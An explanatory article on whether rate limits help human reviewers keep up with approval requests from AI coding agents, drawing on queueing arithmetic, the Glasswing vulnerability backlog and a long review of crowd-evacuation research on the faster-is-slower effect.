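# Rate-limiting AI agents that wait for human approval: what crowd evacuation research does and does not show

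## What happens when AI agents must wait for human approval?

An AI agent that works under human approval may not carry out certain actions, or release certain pieces of work, until a person, the reviewer, approves them. Each such action or piece of work is an approval request. This lets the reviewer stop a harmful action before it happens, but agents can produce requests faster than people can judge them, and the requests then wait in a queue. One way to deal with the queue is a rate limit, which caps how many actions or requests an agent, or all agents together, may make in a period. Research on crowds suggests that a limit might not have to give up speed to gain safety. In some conditions people leave a room sooner when they push less at the door, and perhaps something similar holds for agents and their reviewers.

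### Agents and approval gates

These agents run on large language models, AI systems that take in text and produce text. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent by a loop in which the model plans how to make progress on a task, acts with whatever tools it has, observes the outcome, and repeats. Software around the model, which the paper calls the harness, runs the loop. It turns the model's output into actions, such as running a command or changing a file, and passes the results back to the model as new input. The harness also contains the approval gate. Since the model can act only through the harness, the harness can hold an action back until a person has answered.

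Manual mode in Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, is one example. A programmer gives the agent a task in ordinary language, and at some point the model proposes a command that runs the project's tests. Before running the command, the harness displays it with a short description and the line "This command requires approval". In an example from Anthropic's documentation, the programmer then has four options: yes; yes, and don't ask again about commands of this form; yes, and leave later approvals to an automated reviewer; or no. After a yes, the command runs and its output goes back into the loop. A no normally ends the agent's turn, but if the programmer adds a written comment, the model receives it as the reason and the agent carries on with the task.

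Claude Code usually runs read-only commands, such as listing the files in a folder, without asking for approval, because they change nothing. Users can also write rules that allow a kind of command, forbid it, or always require a prompt for it, and a rule that forbids a command overrides the other two. The harness enforces these rules, so a written instruction to the model can change what the agent attempts but can't override the rules. One approval can also cover a whole batch of work. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent reads the code and writes a plan, and edits normally stay blocked until the user approves the plan. A reviewer can judge a test command in a few seconds, while a plan for rebuilding part of a program may need careful reading.

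Approval gates are common. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 agent products in April 2026 and found that 15 had users approve individual operations while the agent was running. A single instruction to Claude Code to reorganise a program's login code, for example, could bring up dozens of approval prompts, one for each file change, command and call to an outside service.

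OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, gives a rough idea of how often an agent would have to wait for approval. Codex works inside a sandbox, a closed-off area where it may read files, edit some of them and run local commands. In its manual approval mode, it needs the user's permission for anything beyond the sandbox. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) give a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, of which 720, or about one in fourteen, went outside the sandbox and would have interrupted the user. At that ratio, a task of 500 actions would stop 36 times. Trębacz and colleagues call the snapshot illustrative, and the ratio depends on the kind of work and the sandbox's settings.

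Claude Code no longer starts in Manual mode for most people. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced that sessions on three subscription plans would start in auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions instead of the user. According to Anthropic's current documentation, interactive sessions on every plan now start this way. Organisations can turn auto mode off, and Claude Code still prompts users for approval of commands if they have set a rule requiring it. Approving actions one by one has therefore become a choice for users, though they still have to decide what to do with the work their agents return.

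### One person, many agents

When a single agent needs human approval, the main drawback is idle time. The agent stops until the person answers, and the person can't go away for long. An obvious way to use the time between requests is to run several agents at once, but then at least one agent is nearly always waiting for an answer, and the person no longer has any breaks between requests.

In *The Human Is the New Bottleneck*, Danjou describes running a company with AI agents that need frequent decisions from a person. On a busy day, between five and twenty agents work on marketing copy, sales follow-ups, personnel policy and data, and each comes back within a couple of minutes for a decision. Danjou manages about half a dozen on a good day and is "underwater by noon" with fifteen. This is one person's account, without measurements, but the reasoning does not depend on the particular numbers.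 Another agent costs a few cents, but no one can buy another hour of the same person's attention, so it is always tempting to add agents until that person cannot keep up.

Danjou borrows a ratio from research on operators who control several drones, where Olsen and Goodrich named it fan-out in 2004. Fan-out is the number of agents that one person can run:

fan-out = neglect tolerance ÷ interaction time

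Neglect tolerance is how long an agent keeps doing useful work with nobody attending to it, and interaction time is how long a person must attend to it when it stops. If an agent works for 18 minutes between decisions and each decision takes 3 minutes, one person can run six agents. If a new model does the same work in 9 minutes, one person can run only three. The person still makes at most 20 decisions an hour, and each decision still releases the same amount of work, so the faster model reduces the number of agents needed but does not increase the amount of work done. Keeping all six agents running makes the queue for decisions longer.

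Danjou points out that an agent with a long mechanical job can run for hours unattended, which makes the neglect tolerance very large and the person's share of the work very small. The problem arises when work needs a human choice every few minutes. The reviewer can't solve it simply by hurrying, because people lose attention when they decide many requests, most of them harmless. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this effect, called approval fatigue.

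### Software flaws found faster than people fix them

Software security has a well-documented case of AI producing output faster than people can handle it. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected partners access to its Mythos model to look for security flaws in important software. Anthropic also reports flaws to the maintainers of open-source projects and keeps a public ledger of them. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) describes a review of the ledger as of November 2, 2026, by Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck. The ledger had 7,349 entries, or 5,276 after Garrity removed duplicates and withdrawn findings. Of those, 217 were marked "fixed". Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to maintainers and had not yet reported the remaining 193.

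VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that in the eight weeks from September 8 to November, Anthropic's total number of findings grew by 11,813, while the number marked fixed grew by 15. Most of the findings in that total are not in the ledger.

These figures make the repair work look slower than it is. In *Glasswing*, Cornelißen (2026) checked them against Anthropic's dashboard, which counts 629 flaws maintainers have patched, including the 217 marked "fixed". Cornelißen also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and ends its review with an advertisement for its products. But even 629 is only about an eighth of the 5,087 flaws the dashboard lists as reported.

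A low number of fixes does not prove that maintainers are short of time, since they may have looked at the reports and found nothing worth fixing. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic and had analysed 34 by early November. Nineteen of those were not vulnerabilities, and he confirmed six as low in severity. Garrity takes results like this as a sign that the findings are weaker than Anthropic's publicity suggested. That may well be right, but a maintainer still had to spend time reading the nineteen reports to find out.

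The ledger is good evidence that AI can produce output faster than people can deal with it, but not of how an approval queue behaves under load, because the reports in it are waiting for repair. A maintainer who receives a report has to confirm the flaw, then write, test and release a correction. This takes far longer than deciding whether an agent may act, and the model can go on searching in the meantime.

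An earlier stage of the same process comes closer to approval, because Anthropic has had people check findings before sending them out. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports over 29,000 candidate flaws, of which staff had been able to review about 6,000. The company described itself as "bottlenecked on our human capacity" to validate them. Part of its response was to let maintainers opt in to receiving unchecked findings directly. According to Poireault, nearly 5,000 reports went out this way, which shortens Anthropic's queue by shifting the checking to the maintainers.

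### The terms of a queue

A few terms from the study of queues help describe exactly what goes wrong. The arrival rate, written λ, is the number of new approval requests per hour. Review capacity, written μ, is the number of requests per hour that the reviewers can decide at a given depth of review. Throughput is the number they actually decide per hour, correctly or not. The backlog is the number of requests still waiting.

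In this example, one reviewer spends 3 minutes on each request, so μ = 20 requests an hour. Each agent submits three finished changes to a program every hour and starts its next task without waiting for an answer.

- With five agents, λ = 15. The reviewer keeps up, throughput is 15 an hour, and a backlog forms only for a while when several requests happen to come together.
- With ten agents, λ = 30. Throughput stops at 20 an hour and the backlog grows by 10 an hour. After an eight-hour day 80 requests are waiting, which is four hours of work, and a change submitted at that point waits four hours for its turn.
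- With ten agents and a rate limit of 18 requests an hour for all of them together, λ = 18. Throughput is 18 an hour and the backlog stays short.

This calculation assumes that agents keep sending requests without waiting for an answer. An agent that stops at a command prompt cannot send another request until someone answers, so this kind of gate limits the arrival rate by itself. Faster review would also remove the backlog. If the reviewer spends 1 minute on each request instead of 3, capacity rises to 60 an hour, but these numbers don't measure how many of the decisions are wrong.

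Such limits already exist outside approval queues. In *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), Anthropic commits to continue agreeing on "a sustainable pace" with maintainers before it sends a large number of findings to one project. This is in effect a rate limit that the maintainers help set.

In the example, the limit shortened the wait but cut throughput from 20 requests an hour to 18. When review capacity is fixed, a limit cannot raise throughput, because a reviewer who always has something to do is already deciding as many requests as possible. A limit can raise throughput only if capacity falls when too many requests arrive.

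### The argument from crowds

Capacity does seem to fall in this way when crowds gather at a door. In the slower-is-faster effect, which crowd researchers mostly call "faster-is-slower", a group gets through sooner when its members try less hard to go fast. The usual explanation is that people who press forward wedge against each other and briefly block the door.

Applied to agents, the argument has three steps:

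1. Pressing forward less raises the flow of people through a narrow door.
2. A queue of approval requests resembles the door in the respects that matter.
3. So slowing the agents down gets more requests through.

The first step is a claim about people at doors, and the evidence for it is in dispute. The argument depends more on the second step, that approval queues behave like those crowds. Both have many arrivals, a narrow passage and a rate above which the line grows. But the ten agents and their reviewer in the example had all of that, and the limit still lowered throughput. For a limit to help, a growing queue must also slow the reviewer, as pressure from behind is said to slow people going through a door. Requests can't physically jam, so if a crowded queue lowers a reviewer's capacity, it must do so in some other way, such as through tiredness, constant switching between tasks, or extra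 work later to fix mistakes the reviewer missed.

The word "through" in the third step is also a problem, because everyone in a crowd should get out the door, but a reviewer should refuse some requests. A reviewer who approves everything unread handles requests quickly but provides no safeguard, so the conclusion is useful only if it is about requests decided correctly. The conclusion could also be true even if the comparison with crowds is false, because slowing agents might help for other reasons. The following sections test each step separately, beginning with the door.

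## Why can pushing harder slow a crowd at a door?

The usual explanation comes from a computer model of people leaving a room. *Simulating Dynamical Features of Escape Panic* (Helbing, Farkas and Vicsek, 2000) treats each person as a disc that moves under forces. Some of these forces are physical, such as the friction between two bodies. Others represent what people want, such as reaching the door or keeping their distance from strangers, which is why researchers call this the social force model.

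### The forces on one person

The model applies Newton's law, force equals mass times acceleration, to everyone in the room. For a person of mass m and velocity v, the equation is:

m · dv/dt = m · (v₀e − v) / τ + forces from other people + forces from walls

The first term on the right is the person's own drive. Here v₀ is the desired speed, e is the direction of the door, and τ is the time a person takes to adjust their pace, which Helbing and colleagues set at half a second. The drive is zero for someone already walking towards the door at the desired speed. If the crowd holds that person still, the drive becomes a constant push of m·v₀/τ. Everyone in the model weighs 80 kilograms, so a stuck person with a desired speed of 1 metre per second, a normal pace for leaving a room, pushes with 160 newtons. At a desired speed of 5 metres per second, the push is 800 newtons, about the person's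 own weight.

The force from another person is:

f = [A · exp((r − d)/B) + k · g] n + κ · g · Δv · t

The distance between the two people's centres is d, and r is the sum of their radii. They touch when d is smaller than r, and g is then the overlap, r − d, which measures how tightly the two bodies press together. While there is a gap between them, g is zero. The direction n points straight away from the other person, and t points sideways, the way two touching bodies slide past each other. Δv is the difference between their speeds in that sideways direction. A, B, k and κ are constants, and the formula combines three forces:

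- Repulsion, A · exp((r − d)/B), is the wish to keep a distance. With the values Helbing and colleagues chose, it is about 4 newtons at a gap of half a metre and 2,000 newtons at the moment of touching.
- Body compression, k · g, is the resistance of a squeezed body. It adds 1,200 newtons for each centimetre of overlap.
- Sliding friction, κ · g · Δv, holds people back as they slide past each other. At an overlap of 1 centimetre and a sliding speed of 1 metre per second, it is 2,400 newtons.

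Walls act on people in the same three ways. Compression and friction act only on contact, and one person alone doesn't push hard enough to overcome the repulsion and make contact. But pushes add up from one person to the next. In a single file pressing against someone who has stopped, it takes thirteen people with a desired speed of 1 metre per second to reach 2,000 newtons, but only three with a desired speed of 5 metres per second. Friction therefore starts to matter much sooner in a hurried crowd than in a calm one.

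### Two hundred people and one door

Helbing and colleagues put 200 of these simulated people in a room 15 metres square with a single door 1 metre wide, and gave them all the same desired speed. Their bodies were 50 to 70 centimetres wide, so two people of average width could not fit through the door side by side without squeezing.

At desired speeds up to about 1.5 metres per second, the pace of nervous people leaving a room, the crowd left in a regular stream, and a higher desired speed shortened the leaving time. Above 1.5, the stream broke up and the leaving time rose. People converged on the door from the front and the sides, and those behind pressed them together until their touching bodies formed an arch from one side of the door frame to the other, blocking the exit. The crowd kept pushing, which pressed the people in the arch against each other and increased the friction between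 them. When the arch broke, several people came out in a bunch, and then another arch formed.

Cornes, Frank and Dorso (2020), in *Microscopic dynamics of the evacuation phenomena*, studied these stoppages by simulating 225 people leaving through a door just under a metre wide. They returned each person who left to the back of the crowd to keep the pressure constant. At a desired speed of 1.2 metres per second, 180 people got out in about 25 seconds; at 5 metres per second, the same number took about 65. They also sorted the gaps between one person's exit and the next by cause. As desired speed rose, less time was lost to gaps that arose only because people kept their distance, and more was lost to arches. Nearly every gap longer than a second involved an arch. Leaving time is therefore shortest at an intermediate desired speed, because hurrying reduces the first kind of delay but increases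 the second.

The size of the effect in these simulations is less trustworthy than its direction. Letting 180 people out in 25 seconds means about seven a second, but Helbing and colleagues had fitted their model to a measured flow of 0.73 people a second through a 1-metre door, at a somewhat slower walking pace. *Effects of the body force on the pedestrian and the evacuation dynamics* (Sticco, Frank and Dorso, 2020) also reports that the simulated forces are about ten times higher than those measured on real people, although the crowd's overall movement looks realistic.

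Helbing and colleagues could find no suitable data on escape panics to test their model against. Their simulations show that forces of this kind are enough to produce the effect, but not whether real crowds behave this way. Researchers have since run experiments on this question with people, sheep, glass beads and robots.

### Why a narrow door is not enough

Far from any wall, friction between people does not slow a crowd on average, because when a slow walker holds back a faster neighbour, the neighbour drags the slow walker forward with the same force. At a door these effects no longer cancel, because the two ends of an arch of people press against the door frame, which doesn't move. The narrowing also forces people to press together and slide past one another. This is why Helbing, in *Traffic and Related Self-Driven Many-Particle Systems*, concludes that arches need both a bottleneck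 and strong friction between people.

A wider section in a corridor can also create a bottleneck. Helbing and colleagues simulated a corridor 3 metres wide with a wider area in the middle. People spread out in the wider area and then had to squeeze back into the stream at its far end, and their average progress along the corridor was about 20 percent slower than in a straight corridor.

Sticco, Frank and Dorso tested the role of friction indirectly, by making the simulated bodies stiffer. The crowd moved faster at a door, although one might expect stiffer bodies to jam more easily. Stiff bodies overlap less, and friction depends on the overlap, so there was less friction and fewer arches formed. This is good evidence that friction causes the slowdown in this model.

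Arches also form in a very different model, described in *Friction effects and clogging in a cellular automaton model for pedestrian dynamics* (Kirchner, Nishinari and Schadschneider, 2003), where people move between squares on a grid. "Friction" here is the probability that nobody moves when several people try to enter the same square. Adding it made the outflow irregular and the evacuation much longer. So a simulated crowd can block itself without bodies squeezing together, as long as people competing for the same square can all lose their turn.

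Pushing harder can slow a crowd even without friction, but only if the door is hardly wider than one person. *Body and mind* (2022) describes a simulation of 150 people as frictionless discs, on average 45 centimetres wide. At a door of 60 centimetres, the flow fell sharply once desired speed passed 1.7 metres per second. At 70 centimetres the effect was barely visible, and at wider doors it disappeared. The paper also cautions that frictionless discs are a poor description of how people get through very narrow gaps, which is where the effect appeared.

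### Ants do not form arches

Ants fleeing danger through a narrow exit do not block it. Boari, Josens and Parisi (2013), in *Efficient Egress of Escaping Ants Stressed with Temperature*, placed about 160 Argentine ants at a time in a chamber with a metal floor and an exit 2 millimetres wide, about twice the width of an ant. A lamp heated the floor, and the researchers varied the heating rate across 31 trials. The faster the floor heated, the sooner the ants got out.

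At the strongest of these settings, up to a tenth of the ants died, and a still stronger setting killed about 60 percent in a control trial. Even so, the ants did not crowd the exit. In one of the quickest evacuations, the density near it averaged about 15 percent of the closest possible packing. Many ants were not heading straight for the exit. Boari and colleagues suggest that ants cooperate in this way because the colony, rather than the individual worker, reproduces.

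Parisi, Soria and Josens (2014), in *Faster-is-slower effect in escaping ants revisited*, compared ants directly with the social force model. They used video of about a hundred ants of another species fleeing the repellent citronella, and they simulated people in a room of the same shape. At a desired speed of 6 metres per second, the simulated crowd was twelve times as dense at the door as elsewhere in the room. The ants were about equally dense everywhere, whatever the strength of the repellent.

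Yet these ants left fastest when the solution was 75 percent citronella and more slowly when it was undiluted. Parisi and colleagues found that the ants took the fewest backward steps at 75 percent and more at full strength, probably because so much citronella disturbed their senses and movement. Friction could not have caused the slowdown, since there was no jam.

The ants' leaving times had a low point much like the simulated crowd's, but for a different reason. A group that slows down under pressure is not necessarily jamming, because its members may be performing worse. Finding such a curve in another system, such as a reviewer's work, would not by itself show what causes it.

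### How waiting makes a crowd push harder

So far the desired speed has been fixed, but people who wait often become impatient. Helbing and colleagues described this with a formula in which the desired speed rises as progress falls. In the version from Helbing's later review, it is:

v₀(t) = (1 − p) · v₀(0) + p · v_max

Here v₀(0) is a person's desired speed at the start and v_max is the highest it can get. The impatience p is the share of that starting speed that the person fails to reach: p = 1 − (average speed towards the door) ÷ v₀(0). It is 0 for someone who averages v₀(0) and 1 for someone who makes no progress.

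Suppose people start with a desired speed of 1 metre per second and can reach at most 5. If they advance at half the pace they expected, p is 0.5 and their desired speed rises to 3 metres per second, twice the speed at which arches began to form in the simulation with 200 people. Advancing an eighth slower than expected is enough to raise their desired speed to 1.5 metres per second, where arches began to form.

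From then on, impatience makes people push harder, arches hold up the crowd for longer, and the slower progress makes people more impatient. Below the turning point, a somewhat higher desired speed still gets everyone out sooner. A crowd can therefore tolerate small delays for a while and then slow down rapidly.

Helbing uses this feedback to explain "phantom panics", which break out with no fire or other visible threat. A few people walking against the stream cause a short delay, and those at the back, who cannot see why, start to push. The resulting advice is to build wide exits and keep people from walking against a large crowd that is leaving. Helbing considers the formula consistent with observations of crowds, but it is an assumption of the model, not a measured law of how impatience grows.

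### Pushing harder still

In the model, pushing harder slows a crowd only over a certain range of desired speeds, which makes the best speed harder to define. In *Beyond the "faster is slower" effect*, Sticco, Cornes and colleagues (2017) simulated 225 people leaving through a door 1.2 metres wide, at desired speeds of up to 20 metres per second. The crowd left more slowly as desired speed rose from roughly 2 to 8 metres per second, then faster again all the way to 20. In larger crowds the reversal came at a lower desired speed, about 4 metres per second with nearly a thousand people, because more people push from behind.

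To see why, Sticco, Cornes and colleagues reduced an arch to three people, with one trying to slip between two who stand still. The crowd pushes the middle person forward and also presses the other two inwards. The repulsion between them has to balance this pressure, which gives:

overlap = B · ln(push / A)

The overlap grows only with the logarithm of the push, so each doubling of the push adds the same 5.5 centimetres. Friction is proportional to both the overlap and the middle person's speed, which settles where friction balances the push. If x is push / A, the time needed to slip through is then proportional to ln(x)/x, which rises until x is about 2.7 and then falls. The ratio is 0.35 at x = 2, 0.37 at the peak, 0.35 again at x = 4, and 0.23 at x = 10. Up to the peak, a stronger push mostly adds friction, but beyond it the force grows faster than the friction and drives people through.

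The same pattern appears in other simulations, at different speeds:

| Simulation | Door width | People in the room | Leaving slows as desired speed rises | Leaving gets faster again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helbing and colleagues | 1 m | 200 | above about 1.5 m/s | no reversal |
| Sticco and colleagues (2017) | 1.2 m | 225 | about 2 to 8 m/s | above about 8 m/s |
| Cornes and colleagues | 0.92 m | 225, held constant | about 1 to 5 m/s | above about 5 m/s |
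| *Body and mind* | 0.6 m | 150 | about 1.7 to 3 m/s | above about 3 m/s |

It is much less certain that the reversal happens in real crowds than that it happens in the model. Nobody runs at 20 metres per second; such speeds represent the pressure that a larger crowd could build up at lower speeds. In the three-person calculation, the peak comes when bodies overlap by 8 centimetres, but Sticco, Frank and Dorso estimate that the largest realistic overlap is about 6.5 centimetres. Cornes and colleagues also assumed that nobody falls. In the original simulation by Helbing and colleagues, the pressure began to injure people at desired speeds above about 5 metres per second, and the injured became obstacles to others.

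Still, because of this reversal, easing off does not always help, even in the model. In the simulation by Cornes and colleagues, the crowd took about equally long to leave at desired speeds of 2.5 and 10 metres per second, and longest at 5. A crowd that lowered its desired speed from 10 to 5 would therefore get out later, and would have to go below 2.5 to get out sooner. If approval queues followed a curve of this shape, a mild limit on agents could make matters worse even if a strict one would help.

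## Does the effect appear in experiments with real people?

Experimenters cannot put people in real danger, so they ask volunteers to leave a room under different instructions and time them at the door. Some of these drills show the slower-is-faster effect and others show the opposite. Much of the disagreement seems to come from differences in the instructions.

### Drills in which pushing slowed the crowd

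In *Experimental evidence of the “Faster Is Slower” effect* (2014), Garcimartín, Zuriguel and colleagues had 85 architecture students leave a gym through a door 75 centimetres wide. In five runs the students got out as fast as they could without pushing or elbowing. In seven other runs they could also push and jostle, but not shove violently. On average, one person came out every 0.32 seconds without pushing and every 0.38 seconds with it. Pushing therefore added about five seconds to a 27-second evacuation.

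The 95 percent confidence intervals, 0.27 to 0.37 seconds and 0.34 to 0.42 seconds, overlap. That alone does not rule out a real difference, but if the two averages are independent, the margin of error on the difference is about 0.064 seconds, slightly more than the difference itself. Fatigue is an unlikely explanation, because the slow runs did not come later in the morning. The pushing crowd also started faster, with about ten people getting out in the first few seconds, before the door became crowded. Leaving out the start and end of each run would make the difference larger.

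*Experimental proof of faster-is-slower in systems of frictional particles flowing through constrictions* (Pastor, Garcimartín and colleagues, 2015) followed this up with 95 volunteers, who had to leave through a 69-centimetre door as quickly as possible. Depending on the run, they had to avoid all contact, could touch each other softly, or could push softly. To check that these rules made a difference, the researchers measured the pressure on the door frame and the speed at which the group first approached the door. Both rose as more contact was allowed, with approach speeds of 0.41, 0.50 and 0.72 metres per second.

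The flow fell from 2.63 people a second to 2.56 and then 2.43, according to figures in *Influence of selfish and polite behaviours on a pedestrian evacuation* (Nicolas, Bouzat and Kuperman, 2016). The total drop of 8 percent added about three seconds to the whole group's evacuation.

Long stoppages changed much more than the average did. For long gaps between one person's exit and the next, the chance that a gap lasts longer than a time τ falls roughly as a power of τ:

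P(gap > τ) ∝ τ^(1 − α)

A smaller α means that long stoppages are more common. Pastor and colleagues estimated α at 6.8 when people avoided contact and 4.2 when they pushed. At 6.8, gaps longer than twice a given length are about 56 times rarer than gaps longer than that length. At 4.2, they are only 9 times rarer. Pushing made the outflow much less regular, even though the average gap barely changed.

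A later analysis casts doubt on the 8 percent figure. *Systematic experimental investigation of the obstacle effect* (Feliciani, Zuriguel and colleagues, 2020) examined 32 runs with students, using the same door width and three rules. Three of the five authors had also worked on the 2015 paper. Pushing clearly made the crowd denser and its movement less smooth, but had no significant effect on the average flow (p = 0.604, so chance alone would often produce differences this large). The analysis covered each run from the first person out to the last, which includes any fast start.

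Feliciani and colleagues also analysed drills with 165 to 181 Spanish soldiers at a 75-centimetre door. The soldiers could push much harder than the students, and Zuriguel, Echeverría and colleagues (2020), in *Contact forces and dynamics of pedestrians evacuating a room*, describe the behaviour as "from rush to shove". Officers stopped a couple of runs because an arm had caught at the door frame or someone was about to fall. Of the drills described here, these probably came closest to a real emergency. The flow was lower when the soldiers pushed (p = 0.013), but there were only three calm runs and seven with pushing. Feliciani and colleagues add that an earlier, more detailed analysis of the moment-to-moment flow found little or no relation between flow and pushing.

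### Sheep, glass beads and robots

The evidence is clearer for things other than people. Pastor and colleagues filmed a herd of about 75 sheep rushing through a 94-centimetre door to reach food. Sheep are livelier in cool weather, so the researchers compared 20 cool days with 15 warm ones. On cool days the herd approached the door faster, but the average time between one sheep passing through and the next was longer. Temperature may also affect sheep in ways other than making them more or less eager.

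The same researchers ran 500 glass beads down a vibrating slope through a flat hopper, a funnel with an opening three beads wide. A steeper slope pulls the beads harder towards the opening, so its angle stands in for desired speed. The researchers timed the gaps between one bead leaving and the next precisely enough to distinguish flow from clogs. Gaps shorter than 0.05 seconds occurred while the beads were flowing. Longer gaps were clogs, in which an arch of beads blocked the opening until the vibration broke it.

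As the slope got steeper, the beads came out faster between clogs, but each clog lasted longer. The overall flow rose at first because the faster movement between clogs had the larger effect, then fell on steep slopes as the longer clogs outweighed it. Flow was therefore highest at an intermediate slope, much as it was highest at an intermediate desired speed in the simulations. The experiment shows that pressure and friction can produce this pattern without any psychology, although people, unlike beads, can make way for each other.

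The width of the opening can reverse the result. The report by Nicolas and colleagues cited above also describes an experiment with discs 13 millimetres across on a vibrating slope. Some of the discs held magnets that repelled each other, so they avoided contact as polite people do. The magnetic discs got out sooner through a 3-centimetre opening, because the ordinary ones jammed badly, but the ordinary discs were faster through a 4-centimetre opening, at 6.2 a second against 4.7. A mixture with about 60 percent ordinary discs was faster than either, at about 11 a second.

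Colantuono, Ramdan Ferressini and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of crowd size in *Pressure dynamics in the bottleneck flow of self-propelled particles*, using small toy robots that move by vibrating. They varied the number of robots from 30 to 50 in an arena with an exit two robots wide, and put each robot back after it left. Fewer robots got out in a given time when there were more of them in the arena, because clogs lasted longer.

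The exponent α fell from 2.2 with 30 robots to 1.5 with 50. Below 2, the average gap has no finite value. It keeps growing with longer observation because a few very long clogs dominate it. In practice, the researchers removed a robot by hand whenever a clog lasted more than two minutes.

Force sensors on both sides of the exit help explain this. The force was about the same for every crowd size while robots were flowing out, but during clogs it was higher in larger crowds. It dropped when a robot got out, then built up again roughly with the square root of time, so a clog that lasted four times as long built up about twice as much extra force. This fits a theory that arches settle as they age and become harder to break.

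The experiment shows that outflow can fall when more robots are waiting. It does not test whether slower robots would get out sooner, because all the robots had the same kind of motor. For approval queues, comparing crowd sizes may be more useful than comparing speeds, because a rate limit mainly changes how many requests are waiting.

### Drills in which hurrying helped

In *Pedestrian flows through a narrow doorway* (2016), Nicolas and colleagues give a full account of a drill with more than 80 people and a 72-centimetre door. People who had left walked round and re-entered, so each run produced about 250 passages through the door. The researchers picked some people at random to behave selfishly. They let these people elbow their way through with mild contact but not push, and told the others to avoid contact and keep their distance.

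The flow through the door rose steadily with the share of selfish walkers. When everyone was in a hurry, it was 1.26 people a second with no selfish walkers, 2.20 when they made up 71 percent of those passing the door, and 2.41 when everyone was selfish. For a polite crowd in no hurry, it was 1.01. Arches of three or four people formed in the most selfish crowds but broke within about a second. Most settings were run only once. Still, the flow nearly doubled, while two runs under the same conditions differed by only 7 percent.

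When selfish people accounted for 18 percent of the passages, the total flow rose to 1.39 people a second, but the polite walkers got out more slowly than they had when no one was selfish.

Haghani, Sarvi and Shahhoseini (2019), in *When ‘push’ does not come to ‘shove’*, looked for the door width below which hurrying slows a crowd. They tested 114 people at doors from 60 to 120 centimetres wide, with three levels of rush, and found no such width. Even at 60 centimetres, people who pushed harder got out sooner. At the strongest level the crowd behind the door reached nine people per square metre, so the result does not come from a loose or half-hearted crowd. However, the researchers did not allow aggressive shoving.

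*Examining effect of architectural adjustment on pedestrian crowd flow at bottleneck* (Shi, Ye and colleagues, 2018) compared walking with slow running, again without pushing. Fifty students left through a door 1.2 metres wide in 14 room layouts. On an open track, the same students walked at 1.31 metres per second and ran slowly at 2.62. Slow running raised the flow through the door in every layout. In the standard layout, the flow rose from 2.67 to 3.37 people per second per metre of door width.

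Arches were unlikely with such a wide door and no pushing, so this result is weak evidence against the effect in tighter conditions. It counts more against the simulations. In one of them, a crowd at a door of the same width left more slowly once desired speed passed about 2 metres per second, although that crowd had 225 people.

### Why the drills disagree

| Experiment | People | Door width | Roughest behaviour allowed | Flow when people tried harder |
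|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garcimartín and colleagues | 85 | 75 cm | moderate pushing | 16% lower |
| Pastor and colleagues | 95 | 69 cm | soft pushing | 8% lower, not significant in the later analysis |
| Feliciani and colleagues, soldiers | 165–181 | 75 cm | hard pushing | lower, but with only three calm runs |
| Nicolas and colleagues | over 80 | 72 cm | mild contact | 91% higher |
| Haghani, Sarvi and Shahhoseini | 114 | 60–120 cm | pushing without shoving | higher at every width |
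| Shi and colleagues | 50 | 120 cm | no pushing | 26% higher in the standard layout |

Door width explains part of the pattern. *A well-motivated model of pedestrian dynamics* (Üsten, Sieben and colleagues, 2026) reviews the experiments and concludes that clogging lowers the flow only when the door is narrower than about 80 centimetres and people are very highly motivated. One of its examples is a 1996 aircraft evacuation study by Muir and colleagues, who paid extra to people who were among the first out. The payment gave people a reason to compete, which an instruction to hurry does not. High motivation shortened the evacuation when the opening was wide and lengthened it when the opening was narrow.

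A narrow door isn't enough to make hurrying slow a crowd down, though, since hurrying helped in two drills with doors of 72 and 60 centimetres. Crowd size doesn't distinguish the two outcomes well either, because the crowds of 85 and 95 that slowed down were about as large as the crowds of 80 and 114 that sped up.

The drills' different instructions are a better explanation. Garcimartín, Pastor and their colleagues told everyone to leave as fast as possible, even in the calm runs, and varied only how much people could push. Their two drills therefore tested the effect of pushing on people who were already hurrying. Nicolas and colleagues forbade pushing throughout and tested the effects of selfishness and hurrying, by comparing polite people with selfish ones and relaxed people with hurried ones.

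The flow rates fit this reading. The polite crowd left at 1.26 people a second, while the volunteers who had to avoid contact but leave as quickly as possible left at 2.63, through a slightly narrower door. Nicolas and colleagues suggest that trying harder still increased the flow in their own crowds, but had already begun to reduce it in the 2015 drill. If so, the flow roughly doubles when a polite crowd becomes determined, then drops by less than a tenth when people start to push. The two drills used different people and different doors, so this combined curve is only a rough guide.

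The result at the 60-centimetre door remains hard to explain, because people pushed in a very dense crowd and still got out sooner. Haghani, Sarvi and Shahhoseini suggest that flow falls only when pushing turns into explicit shoving, or perhaps when the crowd is larger. But the 2015 drill allowed only "soft pushing", which does not sound rougher than what their own volunteers did. Words like "push" and "shove" are too imprecise for comparing experiments, and settling the matter would take force measurements from both kinds of drill.

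### Obstacles in front of the door

Helbing and colleagues also predicted from their model that a well-placed column in front of an exit would speed up evacuation by reducing the pressure on people at the door. If real crowds slow down because of pressure, a column should help them too, so experiments with obstacles test the explanation indirectly.

Obstacles can improve the flow of grains, sheep and mice, but their position matters. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which an obstacle 80 or 100 centimetres from the door improved the flow of sheep, while one at 60 centimetres made it worse. Their own experiments with people also had mixed results. With the door in the middle of the wall, six arrangements of a column had effects ranging from a 6 percent decrease in flow to a 14 percent increase at slow running speed. Moving the door to a corner of the room, without any column, increased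 the flow by 24 percent.

The runs with soldiers were a harder test. In some of them, a water-filled cylinder, a metre across and weighing about a ton, stood 50 to 70 centimetres from the door. The first paper on these runs, *Redefining the role of obstacles in pedestrian evacuation* (2018), concluded that an obstacle does not necessarily change the flow. Feliciani and colleagues found that the cylinder lowered the flow when the soldiers pushed (p = 0.005) and made no significant difference when they did not. Most of the congestion moved from the door to the spaces between the cylinder and the wall.

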